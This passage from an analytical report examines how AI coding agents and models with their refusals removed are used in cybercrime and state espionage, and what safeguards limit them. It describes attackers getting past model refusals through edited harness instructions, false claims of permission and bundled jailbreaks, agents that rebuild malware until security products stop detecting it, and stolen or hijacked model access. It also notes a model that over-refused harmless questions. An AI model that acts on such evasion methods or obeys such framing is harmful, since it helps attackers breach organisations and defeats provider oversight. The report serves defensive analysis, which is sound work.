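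Nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of misuse they detect. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that number doesn't measure success without an estimate of how many it missed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic missed some misuse until outsiders alerted them. Meta tipped OpenAI off about a Chinese propaganda operation, and an independent researcher led Anthropic to a romance-scam service that advertised Claude among its models. That service had more than 10,000 monthly users, who could use Claude without opening Anthropic accounts.

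Providers also choose which cases to publish and judge how well their own safeguards worked. Anthropic reported that an agent running on its model did most of the work of an espionage campaign and that the company caught it. That account advertises both the model and the company's monitoring.

OpenAI and Google mostly found productivity gains in 2025, while Anthropic described agents replacing whole teams. The difference comes partly from the products, since the malware developers in OpenAI's October report used ChatGPT to write code that they ran elsewhere, whereas Claude Code ran commands in the attacks themselves. OpenAI also applied a different test, asking whether its models had given people abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. An extortionist who could have found every tool online would not meet that test, but could still gain a great deal from an agent that runs the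 tools against 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic's claims are about this saving in labour, but neither its August report nor its November one compared the hours worked with those of a similar group working without a model.

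## What stops a casual user?

Unlike the people in the 2025 threat-intelligence reports, most people who use an agent have no plan to cause harm. They want a program repaired or a question answered, and if they cause harm it is by accident or out of curiosity. A smaller number, like the man with the grudge, want to hurt someone but don't know how. Careless users mostly keep the safeguards the vendor switched on. Someone with a grudge will look for a workaround, and by late 2026 he could buy one by subscription.

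### What careless users do with the settings

The best figures on defaults come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code. Users approved 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands in those prompts were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users weren't reading them. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, so they do object when the question seems worth their attention.

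Many users also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users grant more freedom as they gain experience. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for sandboxes.

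Fatigue is a major reason users stop reviewing what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble between agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. Users who do read a prompt may not understand it, since it usually shows a raw command, which people without technical training typically can't judge (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

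To test how well the prompts work when people leave them on, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that reviews each action in the user's place blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

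On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made that classifier the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Users who had already chosen another setting kept it. If the quarter of sessions that start without prompts stay that way and all the others move to the new default, the share of dangerous commands stopped would rise from about 10 per cent (0.75 × 13.6) to about 67 per cent (0.75 × 89) without any user deciding to be more careful.

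The real gain is probably smaller, because the testers were working on somebody else's project and had less to lose than a developer with his own files at risk, and because Anthropic was justifying a product change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than its user wanted. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

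Sandboxes could do the same job without judging each command. Anthropic reported that approving whatever stays inside the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. But a user has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A careless user is unlikely to do this, so a sandbox helps him only if the vendor has already configured it.

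None of this restrains a user who means harm. The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, and the man with the grudge did. It blocks some actions even when the user authorises them, such as sending secrets to outsiders, but he can leave that mode or run the command himself.

### When the default has no refusals

A curious user can also end up with a model stripped of its refusals without looking for one. Tom's Hardware reports that a popular YouTuber has released one for home computers, a small Qwen model that runs as an always-on agent with access to the web, email and a calendar. Its page says it has no refusals and asks people to use it responsibly. He says he drew the line at harming oneself or others, but it is unclear how the model handles such requests. Many of his followers presumably want a private assistant, not help with crime. Refusals would rarely have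 mattered to them, but some may have helped when a web page told the agent to do something destructive.

Strict defaults can drive people to models without refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about biology and computer security, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Some of them are now potential customers for companies that sell models without refusals. An approval prompt or refusal that works only if users leave it in place has to be tolerable to them.

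### Paying for a model that doesn't refuse

Someone with a harmful plan can choose from thousands of models with their refusals removed, but a laptop can run only the small ones. A company in Palo Alto removes the refusals from strong open-weight models and sells access to them through a web page or an API, so users don't have to run the models themselves. Gizmodo reported that the company's newest product was a version of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published only a month earlier.

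The service still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Its customers can add their own moderation layer, which suits a business building a product but doesn't stop a customer who wants to misuse the service. SC Media reports that the company is working on ways to prevent violence and has not yet introduced robust identity checks.

Its co-founder argues that security teams have to reproduce what attackers do and should be able to "move as fast as possible". Hugging Face's trouble with hosted models during its own break-in lends some support to this argument. Some security companies find models with their refusals removed useful for simulating attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune models themselves. One AI safety expert compares models with their refusals removed to sociopaths and predicts that people will use them for harm. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations,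 an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Gizmodo found no federal rule that requires particular safeguards, and the voluntary government check on new models exempts open-source ones.

The founders make a good argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for giving it to people whose identities nobody has checked. OpenAI already verifies members of its own programme for defenders, and a competent security team could remove a model's safeguards and host it itself. The founders' company adds the hardware and set-up, which unskilled customers need most. However, it could check requests and close accounts if it chose to.

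Other sellers are harder to justify. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a chatbot that advertises to criminals on the open web, with five price levels and payment in cryptocurrency. ThreatDown found it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company. A provider that notices the traffic can cut off a reseller like this, but it couldn't cut off a seller running its own open model.

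### What 200 customers bought

In December 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University published a study that included the leaked source code of a "hacker AI" sold on the dark web. More than 4,000 people had registered for the service and about 200 had paid. It ran on an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with standing instructions to act like an AI without restrictions, and based its answers on publicly available articles about computer security. The service advertised automatic port scanning and self-rewriting viruses, but it had neither.

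Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) identifies the model as Mistral-7B. The seller may not have needed to remove its safeguards, since a version of Mistral-7B already answered many harmful requests in TamperBench's tests before any tampering. Similar services sell for $60 to $700, so 200 customers paying once would have brought in $12,000 to $140,000.

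Two hundred buyers is tiny next to the downloads of free stripped models, which might suggest that very few unskilled people want such a tool. Figures for other services are similar. Xakep's *В Palo Alto Networks изучили LLM для хакеров* (2025) reports that one commercial service had 571 subscribers to its Telegram channel and a free rival claimed just over 500 registered users. The security company Group-IB counted at least three sellers with more than 1,000 customers between them in January 2026.

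But the leak covers only one service, and it was a poor one. Anyone who tried it and saw that it retold public articles had reason not to pay. Some of the 4,000 accounts must also belong to researchers, journalists and police. People with a little more knowledge would have downloaded a better model for free, so they would not appear in the count.

Red Security, a Russian security company, analysed more than 700,000 advertisements on criminal forums between October 2025 and October 2026. Advertisements for complete AI services, as opposed to loose prompts and instructions, tripled in a year and reached 34 per cent of the posts about using AI for attacks and fraud. Red Security concludes from this supply that there must be demand. That is fair up to a point, but sellers can also post any number of advertisements for products that don't exist.

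The 200 customers are better evidence of how skilled such users are than of how many there are. They paid for something they could have had free and apparently couldn't tell beforehand that its main features were fictitious, so they will also have trouble judging what it writes. An analyst at the security company Solar told Vedomosti that some buyers may not know that public models exist.

### What he still has to get right

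If the man with the grudge avoids the frauds and pays for a capable model with no refusals, someone else provides the hardware. He still has to know what to ask for, recognise a wrong answer and accept the risk of arrest.

In October 2025 Igor Kuznetsov, who runs Kaspersky's global research team, told the Russian news site Gazeta.Ru that not just anyone could ask an AI for malware and instructions and then carry out an attack. His team had tried it on practice machines built for training penetration testers. The models solved basic exercises but failed as the tasks got harder. He thought this was because people publish solutions to the easy exercises, which the models then reuse.

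That explanation has aged badly, given how the newest closed models performed against AISI's simulated network a year later. His observation about unskilled users has held up better. He complained of AI-written reports that looked entirely convincing but described software flaws that didn't exist. A professional can discover this in an afternoon, but someone without training may not discover it until the victim's security team detects the attack, if at all. When Palo Alto Networks asked a criminal chatbot for ransomware in 2025, the chatbot wrote a script that encrypted files, but a person still had to rework the code to get it past ordinary defences.

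An agent removes part of this burden by running its own commands and seeing whether they work. But a beginner may not realise that a noisy agent, like those in Shankar's test, can alert the victim.

People can also buy hacking skills without using AI. An earlier study by Positive Technologies used more than 4,300 advertisements to estimate what the tools and services for an attack would cost.

| What the buyer wants | Estimated cost |
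|---|---|
| A standard "hacker AI" subscription | $20–50 a month |
| Overwhelming a website with traffic | $20 (median) |
| A phishing campaign for company passwords | $158 |
| A ransomware attack on a small organisation | $358 |
| A ransomware attack on a large company with a professional security team | $3,900 |
| A break-in to a well-defended network through an unknown flaw | $33,000 |

The subscription price in the first row is an estimate that a threat analyst at the security company BI.ZONE gave Vedomosti. All but the last two rows fit within RAND's $1,000 budget for a lone amateur. The man could therefore have attacked a small firm's mail accounts before agents existed, for about the price of a few months' chatbot subscription. These estimates leave out the buyer's time and the money he would lose to scammers. The low-skill ransomware seller whom Anthropic banned was also part of this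 market, so a provider's safeguards sometimes affect buyers through their suppliers.

So few people buy these services that fear of being caught seems to deter casual users more than price does. Sellers of criminal chatbots know this, so they promise anonymous registration, payment in cryptocurrency and no stored data, but a buyer has to trust a criminal to keep those promises. The man with the grudge also has to worry that if someone copies his old manager's inbox, the company will probably suspect him first.

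Fear of being caught is a weaker deterrent for people who don't expect to get away. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a skyscraper. The claim may be false, and nobody can check it. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, worries less about the information these models give than about their tone. He has watched models with their safeguards removed respond cheerfully to the idea of building a bomb, and he fears how that affects someone with no other company. A model that refuses at least avoids encouraging such a person.

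Unmodified models don't reliably stop a casual user either. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark that compared the main closed and open-weight models on their willingness to help terrorists, and calls the results poor. An unskilled person planning a terrorist attack may get some help without removing any safeguards.

### How long the safeguards hold

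A vendor's default safeguards should keep working for careless users as long as the vendor leaves them on and users can tolerate them. These users aren't attacking the safeguards, but they gradually tire of prompts and switch them off. A vendor can repair that by changing the default again, as Anthropic did. The defaults don't protect someone whose first agent came from a YouTuber or a fork.

Refusals in open-weight models stop someone with a plan only until another person removes the refusals, which took about a month for GLM-5.3. Refusals on hosted models stop them only until they think to try another site.

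Server-side safeguards on the strongest closed models delay a casual user for longer, because he relies on the agent to plan the attack, which exposes all of it to the provider. This protection lasts until an open model can do the same work. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open models take 5 to 13 months to catch up on hacking tasks, so a paid site could offer him something comparable within about 6 to 14 months of a closed model's release. The estimate may overstate how quickly open models catch up, because the study relied partly on benchmarks where the best systems already score near the maximum.

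Each new release also reduces how much a casual user has to know. The study projects that by December 2027 agents will complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about 48 hours if progress continues at its current pace, or 24 hours if it slows. If an agent can plan, test and correct its own work on tasks that long, a beginner has little to do except choose the target. Identity checks at the companies that host stripped models would still give him reason to fear being identified, at least until he can run the same models on an ordinary laptop.

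## What stops a criminal group?

A criminal group has the skill to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the money to rent computers to run it and the experience to notice when its answers are wrong. Yet in most of the criminal cases that companies published in 2026, the attackers used commercial models, usually Claude. This is partly because providers can report only what they see on their own models. But commercial models also work better, and their safeguards mostly slow attackers down and force them to replace accounts, which a group with months to work can manage.

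### Choosing a model

In spring 2026, Check Point Research followed discussions on criminal forums about which AI models to use. Less skilled users debated whether to use a commercial model, a jailbreak service or an open model on their own machines, where nobody monitors them. More advanced attackers combined all of these, using commercial models where they could and switching to open or uncensored ones when a provider restricted the output.

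The developers of EvilTokens, a subscription phishing service, built this division of labour into their product. Its fake pages trick victims into granting access to their Microsoft email accounts. A small open-weight model then reads up to 5,000 of a victim's emails for account numbers and payment deadlines, and a larger one drafts a fraudulent payment request in the victim's style. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only translates stolen emails, which looks harmless to a provider. Check Point thinks the developers kept the riskiest writing away from OpenAI because it monitors its models more closely, though the small model was also a cheap way to read in bulk. They also included a jailbreak, so subscribers don't need to know how to get past a refusal.

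The criminal who got past Claude's refusals by changing his harness's standing instructions broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. He used Claude Code for the attacks and GPT-4.1 to analyse what he stole. Researchers who recovered his files counted 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. He gave about one prompt for every five commands, so he steered the agent far more than the ARTEX operator, whose agents ran on their opening goals alone. The refusals delayed him by little more than the time it took to change one file.

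### Four campaigns that got past the safeguards

CrowdStrike studied four attackers who, between May and August 2026, let agents choose and carry out the next step of a break-in. It could see how the attackers worked because they had left their attack frameworks in public web folders. The table combines the accounts in kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* and Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026).

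| Attacker | Model and harness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English speaker | Two Claude Code agents, one to choose each step and one to carry it out, plus an open-source attack framework | At least 15 Argentine medical organisations targeted; passwords stolen, and medical records from at least one |
| Probably a Chinese speaker | Claude through a Chinese proxy service, in two set-ups with different degrees of independence | More than 20 targets; break-ins at government bodies in two countries |
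| Indonesian with little security training | Claude Code with 819 "skills", ready-made files of instructions and code, from public sources | Several Indonesian government domains and some private companies compromised |
| Russian-speaking group | Claude Code, running a seven-stage workflow from a single command | Corporate customers' data stolen from an American software vendor; one government domain compromised |

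All four got past the safeguards of the commercial models they used. But CrowdStrike would have had no campaign to study if the safeguards had stopped an attacker, so these cases don't show how often attackers succeed. It's also unclear whether all four were after money. Criminals can sell medical records and customer lists, but a spy might want the same data, and neither outlet reports a motive.

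CrowdStrike infers, with moderate confidence, that agents are turning basic break-ins into a commodity. It expects that within 12 months low-skilled attackers could run campaigns on the scale of organised criminal groups. Its best evidence is the Indonesian attacker, who compromised government domains with only basic security knowledge. But he sometimes had to push the model manually to keep trying, and nobody knows how far he would have got against the same targets with ordinary hacking tools.

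Anthropic's September report makes the stronger claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Researchers at the network company Cisco disagree in Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*. They studied prompt logs that criminals' coding agents had left behind and concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely decides what he gets out of AI. Novices built working but limited tools that were hard to improve, while experts built effective attack platforms. Both claims could be partly right, since an agent may get a beginner into a badly defended server but leave him unable to do much there.

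Cisco Talos found that refusals gave little protection. Attackers usually got past them by claiming to own the target or to be taking part in a hacking competition. One man said he was testing the defences of his home network, and a model helped him build a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic. He seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. The model began to object when he asked for changes, but by then he had the basic tool. Because he didn't understand the code, he had to argue with the model over every repair, whereas a more skilled programmer would have made the repairs himself.

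Approval prompts didn't slow any of these attackers, since they controlled their own harnesses. A French-speaking credential thief in the Cisco Talos logs had pre-approved 121 kinds of command so that his agent could work with few interruptions.

### An operator whom the models refused

Refusals were a bigger obstacle for a lone operator in Taiwan whom the security company Acronis investigated. According to its November 2026 report, *BOSSAI*, he ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and emergency services. Commercial models helped him build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a flaw. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law.

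He fell back on stripped models that he ran himself. They were less capable and made frequent mistakes, and he had too little computing power for them. He had also told his agents not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their instructions. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) adds that several of his tools ran without approval prompts.

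The weaker set-up still did damage. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the agents took case records from Taipei's emergency dispatch system and collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico. In Thailand, they identified 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three of those universities. Acronis could reconstruct the attacks because the operator had left more than 90,000 files on a misconfigured server.

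Acronis presumes he wanted to make money, but says it is unclear whether he had any goal beyond compromising as many organisations as possible. It also calls his campaigns espionage. He may therefore not have been a profit-seeking criminal.

This is the clearest public case of refusals pushing a fairly capable attacker onto worse tools, but it may also show how easily an attacker could avoid that. Several models asked him to prove that he had permission, and Acronis doesn't know what they would have done if he had forged a letter. The attackers in the Cisco Talos logs often succeeded just by claiming permission. A criminal group whose members share what works would probably learn to lie sooner than someone working alone.

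### Someone else's key

Companies that build products on a closed model identify themselves to the provider with an API key, a string of characters their software sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests at the company's expense. Anthropic found that several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, collected these keys during other break-ins. Anthropic tracks these clusters together as GTG-50014.

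One French-speaking member used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. A second program looked for access tokens from a code-sharing site. The two searches supplied the credentials for most of the confirmed break-ins linked to him.

The affiliates used one stolen AI key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit they had already compromised. The French-speaking member also kept working on his online shop for stolen payment cards.

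Other break-ins by these affiliates were larger. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers, then copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says agents did nearly all the work.

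An ordinary script can also copy two thousand tokens quickly, so the agents probably saved more time by working out where each unfamiliar system kept its valuable data. Anthropic often saw operators who didn't understand the victim's systems give an agent a general goal. People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents stole and decided how to make money from it.

Anthropic banned the affiliates' accounts, contacted victims and informed the authorities. But a ban works poorly against a stolen key, because closing the account cuts off a paying customer who is also a victim of the crime. The provider has to find and cancel the stolen key instead, and the thief can then switch to another. A political hacker whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that his requests blended in with the owners'.

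Criminal groups steal keys for cover and resale as well as to save money, and a group that already breaks into companies gets them almost free. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) describes a marketplace that resold unauthorised access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 per cent below their prices. That discount would save $280 to $900 on a two-week ARTEX operation, which Check Point estimated at $700 to $1,500. The saving is small compared with the $1.5 million to $2.5 million that another group, GTG-50020, wanted for the data it took from a single victim.

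Sellers on this market can also cheat their buyers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. It also stole their Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. A criminal who buys discounted access may therefore get a weaker agent and lose his credentials to another gang.

### Someone else's computer

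Some attackers hijack models that their owners have left open to the internet. In summer 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack agent mistook it for a real model and sent it the agent's full instructions. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the operators instructed the agent to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software on victims' machines. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval, and the instructions came with about 74 tools.

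Hijacking matters more for mining than for extortion, because mining on other people's machines probably earns little from each one. If every step sent 50,000 tokens to the model, 100,000 steps would use 5 billion tokens. At the 2 to 4 cents per million that ARTEX seems to have cost, they would cost $100 to $200. A miner might not earn that back, but if he hijacks a model, its owner pays and he has no account for a provider to ban.

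The operators still expected some of the hijacked models to refuse, since a company's server may pass requests on to a commercial model. So they included a jailbreak that presented password theft as ordinary programming work. Symantec can't say how well the jailbreak worked, because the decoy didn't run any of the agent's tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026).

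The honeypot also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most only checked whether a model was there or tested stolen keys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec did not say how many attackers or victims there were. According to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, the researchers had no evidence that anyone had used the tool in large-scale attacks. The instructions show what the operators wanted the agent to do, which is weaker evidence than a list of victims.

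Zenity Labs, another security company, has better evidence of actual use. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that the company saw three operators take control of exposed model servers between March and May. One loaded an attack framework and aimed it at a working French auction site. Another loaded HexStrike AI. The researchers blamed software that requires no password unless an administrator turns that protection on. Earlier in the year, SentinelLabs and Censys had counted 175,000 publicly reachable servers running one such program in 130 countries, about half of them set up to take actions as well as write text. Most probably run small models that would struggle with a long break-in, but an attacker can keep looking until he finds a strong one.

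### Extortion with public frameworks

Extortion groups now use public attack frameworks as well. GTG-50020 used one to test victims' web applications without supervision, with a local gateway passing the framework's requests to models. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists an operation called JADEPUFFER, which exploited a known flaw in a platform for building AI workflows and used it to automate database extortion. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told SiliconANGLE that a group it calls REVENANT SPIDER had used an agent in an intrusion, and that agents were now part of ransomware operations.

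Meyers also said that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 "agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. It isn't clear how much an agent has to do before CrowdStrike counts its operator as one, and a company that has started looking for agents will find more of them. The number is reasonable evidence of growth, but a poor measure of how fast agents are spreading among criminals.

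Failed attempts are harder to find in these reports. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* summarises a mostly failed campaign that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reconstructed. An operator connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent and sent it against about 460 targets with a single command. The confirmed results were data taken from 3 network devices and control of 11 other systems, or about 3 per cent of the targets if each counts once. The operator's motive isn't known, but at the prices hosts charge for DeepSeek's models, a criminal can make money with that success rate as long as a few victims have something worth stealing.

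### What would raise the price

The table sets out what each kind of access costs a group and what can cut it off.

| Access | Cost to the group | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Own account with a closed model | Normal fees, plus time spent on cover stories | The provider closes the account |
| Stolen key | The effort of stealing it, often during another break-in | The owner or the provider cancels the key |
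| Resold access | 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price in one market | The provider cuts off the reseller, or the reseller cheats |
| Hijacked server | Searching the internet for one | The owner sets a password |
| Own stripped model | Hardware or rent, and a weaker agent | A computer-rental company closes the account, if the group rents |

Better key security would be the cheapest improvement. Attackers find keys that customers have accidentally exposed in apps, public code and websites. Providers can search public code for their own keys, cap what a key may spend and let customers restrict it to known addresses. If a stolen key lasted three days instead of three weeks, a group would need seven times as many keys. That would hurt a group that found one key by luck but barely slow one that searches 1.8 million apps. The remedy for exposed servers is software that requires a password by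 default.

Identity checks would offer limited protection, because a stolen key bypasses them and criminals have practice at beating them elsewhere. GTG-50020 used an automated operation to open verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. It also used fake verification pages that passed a victim's genuine documents to the real service, then took over the session after the victim completed the check. An AI provider that asked every customer for a passport would face the same methods, but the requirement would still make new accounts more expensive for a group that loses them often.

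Limiting access to a few carefully vetted organisations seems to have worked better. GTG-50020 wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It tricked one AI company's test system into revealing keys for several providers, then used the same methods to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen routes to the model and all failed. This is a single case reported by the provider itself, but few published cases show a criminal group trying so hard to reach a particular model and failing. The attempt also shows that companies with early or special access become targets.

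Providers could also share more of what they see. The man who attacked the Mexican agencies sent his break-ins to Anthropic and his stolen data to OpenAI, so each company saw only half of the operation. Anthropic now publishes indicators of compromise, but attackers can easily change addresses, and publicity alone may not stop them. After the security company Sekoia exposed EvilTokens, the service stayed online and added AI features faster. Check Point notes that attackers' mistakes or a provider's monitoring, rather than victims' defences, exposed every operation in its spring digest. Information from providers may therefore be the only warning a victim gets.

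A criminal group can replace a banned account within minutes, but not a member who goes to prison. The attackers in these cases left investigators plenty of evidence. The French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of his server and the credentials for several of his tools, and the four attackers CrowdStrike described left their whole frameworks in public view. Agents may make an arrest more effective, because if one person can attack nine government agencies, arresting him ends the operation, whereas a gang can carry on after losing a member. But he also has no accomplices who might inform on him, so the police have to rely more on the records that providers, hosts and payment companies keep.

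## What stops a state actor?

Spies who work from their own country are rarely arrested, though arrest is the threat that hurts criminal groups most. An intelligence service can use every route to an agent that criminals use. It can also do things criminals mostly can't, such as run models developed at home, try to steal a closed model's weights, or wait years for a way into a target. Even so, some state-linked groups in 2026 ran their operations on American companies' models, where the provider could watch them.

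### A Russian-linked group on Claude

Sometime between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted an espionage group that it calls GTG-20006 and links to the Russian state. Anthropic's findings agree with public reports that connect the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The group had written its own Claude Code workflows for most of an operation, from researching and registering web domains to sending phishing emails, watching for victims who responded and sorting the stolen data. People stepped in mainly to improve the workflows' instructions. In one workflow, agents checked whether security products had started to recognise the group's malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until it was no longer recognised. Defenders used to slow spies down by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the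 spies to make new ones. Anthropic thinks a capable group could now, in theory, replace its tools faster than defenders can recognise them.

Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies. The total may be much higher, because the group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how it was built. It also took mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels, in order to reach travellers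 connected with Ukraine.

Anthropic doesn't say when it first noticed the group, or how long the group had been using Claude by then. It also doesn't describe any refusal that delayed the group. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on the hotel wifi technique, so at least one security company had found part of the operation from the victims' side. Anthropic could see much more, including the planned targets, the malware, the tests against security products and one operator's nickname. It shared intelligence with governments and other companies, strengthened its safeguards and published indicators of compromise. These steps may protect later targets, but the group had already taken hundreds of gigabytes of data.

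A Russian intelligence service must know that an American company can read what it sends to Claude. It may have found Claude so much better than any model it could run privately that it accepted the risk, or it may have regarded the accounts as expendable. By using Claude, it gave investigators a record of the operation that they would not have had if it had run a model on its own machines.

### Vapor Panda's eleven days

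Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021, began using the ARTEX attack framework on 17 October 2026, mostly with DeepSeek and partly with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Over the next 11 days, a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy. CrowdStrike had never seen the group use AI tools before.

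Press reports give two different counts of victims. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets were compromised, but in its own report it confirmed further activity at only nine. The 140 are roughly 70 per cent of the targets, and include both confirmed compromises and cases where CrowdStrike had moderate confidence, based on evidence, that an intrusion had succeeded. The nine are organisations where it could confirm what the attackers did next, which included installing a backdoor, a hidden way to return.

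The 140 is an estimate of how often the group got in, and nine is the minimum number of times it went further. The group may have ignored most of the places it reached, or saved them for later. CrowdStrike may also have been unable to see inside many of the victims' networks. Either number could be the better guide to the damage, but the 140 is not a count of organisations that lost data.

A person still directed the operation. Recovered transcripts contain instructions in Chinese at decision points, including one to find Windows computers without CrowdStrike's monitoring software. The agents made the operation faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a hacker at a keyboard typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. However, an agent that works by trial and error also wastes more commands.

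One intrusion relied on old data that the operator already had. Help Net Security quotes CrowdStrike's account of the attack, which targeted a Greek government body. The operator gave the agent a 2022 export from the body's mail server, containing authentication keys that apparently hadn't been changed since. With these keys the agent could pose as an administrator and read mailboxes. It then got into the internal network using a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. The head of Greece's cyber security authority has blamed a known Chinese group for a breach at the foreign ministry. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects the two cases, but CrowdStrike didn't name the Greek body.

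The campaign was probably cheap. CrowdStrike measured the planning input for one attack, which would have cost $25 to $210 on DeepSeek's cheaper model. If all 200 attacks had needed as much, the total would have been $5,000 to $42,000, less than half a per cent of RAND's OC4 budget. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* adds that the group may have cut its costs further by running models on its own machines. In that case, no provider could have monitored them.

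### Storm-0940 and the stolen credentials

Another group used ARTEX at about the same time to attack ConnectWise, which sells software and services to companies that manage other firms' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group the company calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. The Chinese government regularly denies conducting or condoning such thefts.

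The best-known figures from this campaign mix two separate attacks. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as writing that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts a minute. A tenant is one organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft gives the same rate for a password-guessing campaign from 10 to 14 October, which covered only 327 accounts at eight organisations. That campaign produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026), no successful ones.

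The attack that worked used credentials stolen from ConnectWise. ConnectWise's customers had given its cloud applications access to their systems, so anyone with the applications' credentials could sign in without a user's password. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security company Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants by 17 October, with more than 300 successes. The attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which Huntress took to indicate "a script working from a target list".

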